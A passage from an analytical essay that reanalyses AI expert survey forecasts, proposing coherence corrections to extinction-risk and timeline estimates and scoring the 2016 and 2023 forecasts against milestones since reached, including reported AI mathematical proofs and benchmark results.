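Almost everyone answered both types of question, so an analyst could correct each person's pair of answers before averaging. Anyone who rated extinction as likelier than "extremely bad" outcomes would have both answers moved to their midpoint, and everyone else's would stay the same. Under the same assumptions, this would lower the general extinction mean from 16.2% to 12.6% or less. The two means differ by 7.2 points, and coherent answers can only narrow that gap. The amount by which incoherent respondents' extinction answers exceed their "extremely bad" answers,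 averaged over the whole group, must therefore be at least 7.2 points. Moving answers to the midpoint takes half of that excess, or at least 3.6 points, off the extinction mean. If the excess were 10 points, for example, the extinction mean would fall to 11.2% and the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes would rise to 14%.

### Percentages and odds have no natural middle

The public put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. An ordinary average of the two is 2.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 0.006%. With eight billion people alive, that is the difference between 200 million expected deaths and fewer than half a million.

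The estimates for extinction from AI show the same pattern. The medians of 2% and 1 in 30 million average to 1% under the first rule and about 1 in 38,000 under the second. In both cases the odds answer barely affects the ordinary average. In the earlier case, that average would be 2.5% whether the odds answer were 1 in 15 million or 1 in 15 billion.

Neither calculation is a correction to ESPAI, which has never asked AI researchers for odds.

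### What coherence weights could change

Nobody appears to have published results from any AI survey that weight respondents by the coherence of their answers. Adamczewski's public code has settings for the question, answer format, curve, error measure and averaging method, but none for this weighting.

Such weights are unlikely to close the gaps between the survey's randomly assigned groups. Random assignment gives each group about the same mixture of careful and careless people, so the same weighting rule treats the groups alike. Grace and colleagues had also removed sets of probabilities that fell over time before they calculated 17 and 34 years, so the 17-year gap is between answers that had already passed the simplest test of coherence.

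A harder coherence test could narrow the gap between question formats if the people who fail it are also more easily swayed by the format. Suppose half the sample fails, and answers on the chance of HLMI within 20 years differ between the two formats by 30 points in the failing half and 10 points in the passing half. The whole sample then shows a gap of 20 points, and counting only the passing half would reduce it to 10. If the gap were 20 points in both halves, weighting would leave it unchanged.

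Weights could also shift the forecasts from both question formats in the same direction without narrowing the gap between them. Suppose the coherent half of respondents gives HLMI an average 30% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the other half gives it 50%. Counting only the coherent half would lower the estimate from 40% to 30% and make the headline date later, whether or not the gap between formats narrowed. Part of such a shift could be an artifact, because people who expect little from AI find the coherence tests easier to pass.

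Removing respondents who fail the simplest test can't change even the overall date much. About 7% failed it by giving falling probabilities somewhere in the survey. If their remaining answers differed by 20 points from everyone else's on the chance of HLMI by 2047, removing them would change the average by 1.4 points, or about a year on the combined curve.

### An analysis the public data allow

AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites anyone to run their own analyses with Adamczewski's code. The code is in a repository, *espai*, by tadamcz, which covers only the questions about timing. An analyst would have to write the rest, but the whole job is feasible without a new survey:

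1. Reproduce the old results with gamma curves, squared error and means. HLMI should come out at 2047. For FAOL, the analyst should find out why Adamczewski gets 2110 and Grace and colleagues got 2116 before correcting anything.

2. Draw separate curves for each answer format, for HLMI, FAOL, the four occupations and all 39 tasks. This would show whether the format effect holds for nearly every milestone.

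3. Test each person's timing answers against each other. In the fixed-years format, HLMI should be no likelier than any of that person's four tasks at 10 and 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, none of the HLMI dates should be earlier than the matching task date. People in the FAOL group forecast five occupations, including the one they expected to be among the last, and FAOL should be no likelier than any of them. None of these comparisons needs a fitted curve. The analyst should leave out tasks that HLMI doesn't strictly imply, such as solving a famous mathematical problem.

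4. Add each person's answers about extinction and "extremely bad" outcomes, using their HLMI forecast, where they gave one, to allow for extinction without HLMI. The analyst should report how many people fail and by how much.

5. Replace each person's answers with the nearest coherent set, then average. Someone who forecast HLMI and four tasks gave fifteen timing probabilities or dates, which ordinary optimization software can handle in an instant. Dates have to become probabilities first, through the fitted curves. The method that Predd and colleagues developed for large panels would help with a correction of all 2,778 people at once. The analyst should also average first and correct afterward, to see whether the order matters.

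6. Apply coherence weights only after correcting with equal weights, so that the two effects stay separate. A sensible range for the tuning parameter β would be 0, 1 and 10. At each setting, the analyst should recalculate the gap between the two formats as well as the headline date.

7. Draw new samples of respondents at random from the real ones, with replacement, and repeat all the steps a thousand times. The spread of the results measures sampling error.

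The published file contains cleaned answers, so it presumably lacks the sets of falling probabilities. The third and fourth steps therefore matter more, because they compare answers that remain after cleaning.

The analyst should also write down the main choices before seeing any results. Two ways of combining curves, two orders of correction and three values of β alone produce twelve headline dates, and the analyst could easily prefer one for the wrong reason.

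### Old and new figures

The second-to-last row of the table shows LEAP's date for AGI without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. This change doesn't repair incoherent answers.

| Correction | Old figure | New figure |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible curves instead of gamma curves | HLMI in 2047 | almost the same |
| Two answer formats reconciled | HLMI in 2040 or 2057 | 2047, as published |
| Two answer formats, chance of HLMI within 20 years | 50% or 30% | 40% |
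| HLMI no earlier than solving long-standing mathematical problems | 2047 and 2050 | 2047 to 2049 for HLMI |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled equally, mean | 2047 and 2116 | the 2070s |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled equally, median (Adamczewski) | 2047 and 2116 | 2073 |
| Loss of control no likelier than extinction from AI in general | 19.4% and 16.2% | about 17% for both |
| Extinction from AI no likelier than "extremely bad" outcomes | 16.2% and 9% | 12.6% for both |
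| The same rule, applied to each person first | 16.2% for extinction | 12.6% or less |
| Public estimates of extinction in percentages and odds | 5% and 1 in 15 million | 2.5% or 0.006% |
| LEAP's AGI date without its condition | 2050 | about 2057 |
| Coherence weighting of AI researchers | HLMI in 2047 | no published result |

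## Which answers came closer to milestones since reached

These corrections make the survey's forecasts consistent, but only events can show whether the forecasts are accurate. The two answer formats could first be scored together in mid-2026, ten years after the first survey, and neither has been clearly more accurate so far. On the hardest mathematics, forecasts in both formats were much too late. They missed by far more than they differed from each other, so averaging them would not have helped.

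### How to score a forecast that is still open

The simplest method is to pick a date, note which milestones machines have reached by then, and apply the squared-error penalty to each forecast for that date. The average penalty, called the Brier score, is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time. The average includes milestones not reached by that date, because "not yet" is also an outcome.

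A forecaster who gives a whole probability curve can be scored at every date instead of one. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the squared gaps between the curve and the outcome, which counts as 0 before the milestone is reached and 1 afterward. If the milestone hasn't been reached, the scorer adds up the gaps only to the present day. *Exploring Metaculus’s AI Track Record* uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions and the continuous score for the rest. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI.

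Scoring forecasts only on milestones that machines have reached favors whoever gave the earliest dates. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten milestones an 80% chance by some year, another gives each 30%, and machines reach three of them by then. On those three, the first forecaster's average squared error is 0.04 and the second's is 0.49. On all ten, the first forecaster's error is 0.46, while the second, whose probabilities implied the correct total of three, has an error of 0.21.

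### The 2016 forecasts in early 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's median forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as "feasible" if a top lab could manage it within a year, so Levermore compared what labs had publicly done by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

By Levermore's count, AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% chance that the right number was between 7 and 15. The forecasts implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, and moving all the dates in either direction would have made it worse:

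| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

The score of 0.21 only matches what someone would have got by giving every task a 31% chance, although nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right share. Respondents had some idea which tasks would come first, since randomly swapping their forecasts between tasks worsened the score to 0.31.

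Levermore's method also penalized the forecasts too heavily. It used only probabilities that respondents had stated, and usually rounded down. The median forecast for writing simple Python code was a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 10, so the method counted it as a 10% chance within five and a half years. It counted six tasks that AI had since achieved as 10% in this way, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty.

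None of this helps to choose between the formats, because Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers. The other group's earliest forecast date was ten years after the survey, which was still more than three years away.

### Both formats after ten years

The ten-year horizon has now passed, so the published medians allow a direct comparison. For 24 of the 32 tasks, one of the three dates in the fixed-probabilities format is exactly ten years, so the group's ten-year probability can be read without fitting a curve. On average, it gave these tasks a 55% chance of being feasible within ten years, and the fixed-years group gave them 40%. Taken at face value, the two groups expected about 13 and 10 of the 24 tasks to be feasible by then.

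The fixed-years forecast was later for 15 of the tasks, the same for five and earlier for four. This is a clearer pattern than Levermore found in a sample of ten tasks. Levermore counted speech transcription among the later forecasts, but the medians AI Impacts published show the reverse, with 65% under fixed years and 50% under fixed probabilities.

Nobody appears to have published a full set of judgments for 2026. However, the milestones that machines had reached by 2023 still count, so they set a minimum for the 2026 total. Eight of the 24 milestones were on Levermore's list, and the one for publishable theorems is arguably a ninth. The scores below show how much the result depends on the remaining milestones.

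| Tasks feasible by mid-2026 | Fixed probabilities | Average of the two | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only these nine | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Also phone banking, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| All 24 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The fixed-years answers came closer if machines can do only nine of the tasks, but not if they can also do three more. The fixed-years group gave those three tasks between a 40% and 55% chance, while the other group gave each a 90% chance. A careful judge could determine which format did better by examining a handful of tasks, though each median comes from so few people that a narrow lead would mean little. These figures don't yet give Grace and colleagues a reason to stop weighting the formats equally.

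### Theorems and Millennium Prize problems

The mathematical forecasts have been much less accurate. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but it took three.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, the company set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest reaches unlimited speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Another AI system then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

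The survey's milestone required a solution "without more input from humans", but the agents got some. OpenAI staff moved agents over from other problems, showed them an AI-generated solution to a simpler problem about fluids, and used software to pass the best ideas between groups. A strict judge might therefore decide that the milestone wasn't met. But the survey asked only what a leading lab could do within a year if it chose to, and it seems such a lab could easily automate those steps in that time.

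The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is more famous but fits the milestone's wording less well, because it was a collaboration and the milestone describes a machine working from a list. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof while working with Anthropic's model Claude. Independent mathematicians ran the proof's 17 million lines of Lean through several proof-checkers the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

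For theorems publishable in top journals, the 2023 forecast was 22 years. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* mentions other decades-old problems that AI helped to solve in 2026, including one that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. AI can evidently prove publishable theorems, and this is starting to look routine. But the milestone also requires the machine to come up with the theorems itself, and people had posed all of these problems. Respondents expected this milestone five years before the solution of the famous unsolved problem, but coming up with the theorems may take longer.

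Grace and colleagues don't give the 2023 task forecasts separately by format. The 2016 medians do allow the comparison:

| Milestone | Reached | 50% date, fixed probabilities | Chance within 10 years, fixed probabilities | Chance within 10 years, fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | by early 2023 | 5 years | 90% | 50% |
| Write simple Python code | by early 2023 | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
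| Transcribe noisy speech | by early 2023 | 10 years | 50% | 65% |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | by early 2023 | 10 years | 50% | 30% |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2026, arguably | 50 years | 10% | 5% |

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would match the best students in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The fixed-years group gave this a 5% chance within ten years, and the other group thought it would take 15 years to reach a 10% chance. A system that can settle the Navier–Stokes problem can presumably match those students too. The two forecasts shouldn't count as independent misses, since both missed the same jump in mathematical ability.

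A forecast can be reasonable even if the event comes 24 years before its 50% date. The 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 10% after four years and 50% after 24. If the curve for unsolved problems had a similar shape, respondents put the chance of a solution by late 2026 at a little under 10%. Across 39 tasks, some events this unlikely should happen, and these ones draw attention because they happened early.

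### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, leave less room for dispute over whether a milestone has been reached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's September 2025 finding that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

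Its LEAP panel then made a similar mistake. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks in percentages, but GPT-5.2 still reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

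A different group did better. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

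Two forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high, and two were too low. The forecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

These forecasters had mostly found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. That half were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference could be chance. The results therefore don't show that people with short timelines understand AI better than the ESPAI respondents do. Forecasting one year ahead, with a recent score to start from, is also much easier than forecasting for 2047.

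### What averaging can't fix

For publishable theorems, the groups asked in the two formats gave 10% and 5%. Machines arguably reached this milestone within the ten years, so both answers were at least 90 points too low, though they differed by only 5 points. Their average, 7.5%, has a penalty of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 10% answer and 0.90 for the 5% answer. When two answers are both too low or both too high, their average is always worse than the better of the two.

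The ordinary tasks don't show this pattern. The two groups' average forecasts for the 24 tasks were 55% and 40%, and machines are known to do at least 38% of them. If machines could do between 10 and 13 of the tasks by mid-2026, the true share lies between the two forecasts, and averaging them was sensible.

By early 2023, Levermore found, AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in writing and coding but more slowly in games and robotics. For example, respondents had given robots an even chance of being able to fold laundry within five and a half years, but robots could not do it by then. Rather than move every date earlier, survey researchers would do better to measure the error separately for each kind of task and adjust the forecasts of that kind that are still unresolved.

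If respondents are as wrong about HLMI as they were about mathematics, the right date could be well outside the 2040–2057 range, and reconciling the formats would not reveal the error. The mathematical results alone are a weak reason to bring the date forward by decades, since HLMI requires machines to master every task, including those on which progress has been slow.

The estimates of catastrophe can't be scored in this way. Human extinction is a single event, so there are no similar outcomes to average over, and if it happened nobody would be left to do the scoring. If humanity reaches 2100, someone who gave extinction a 5% chance would get a penalty of 0.0025, and someone who gave it 1 in 15 million would get practically none. But even if the true risk were 5%, humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving, so survival would be weak evidence of who judged the risk better.
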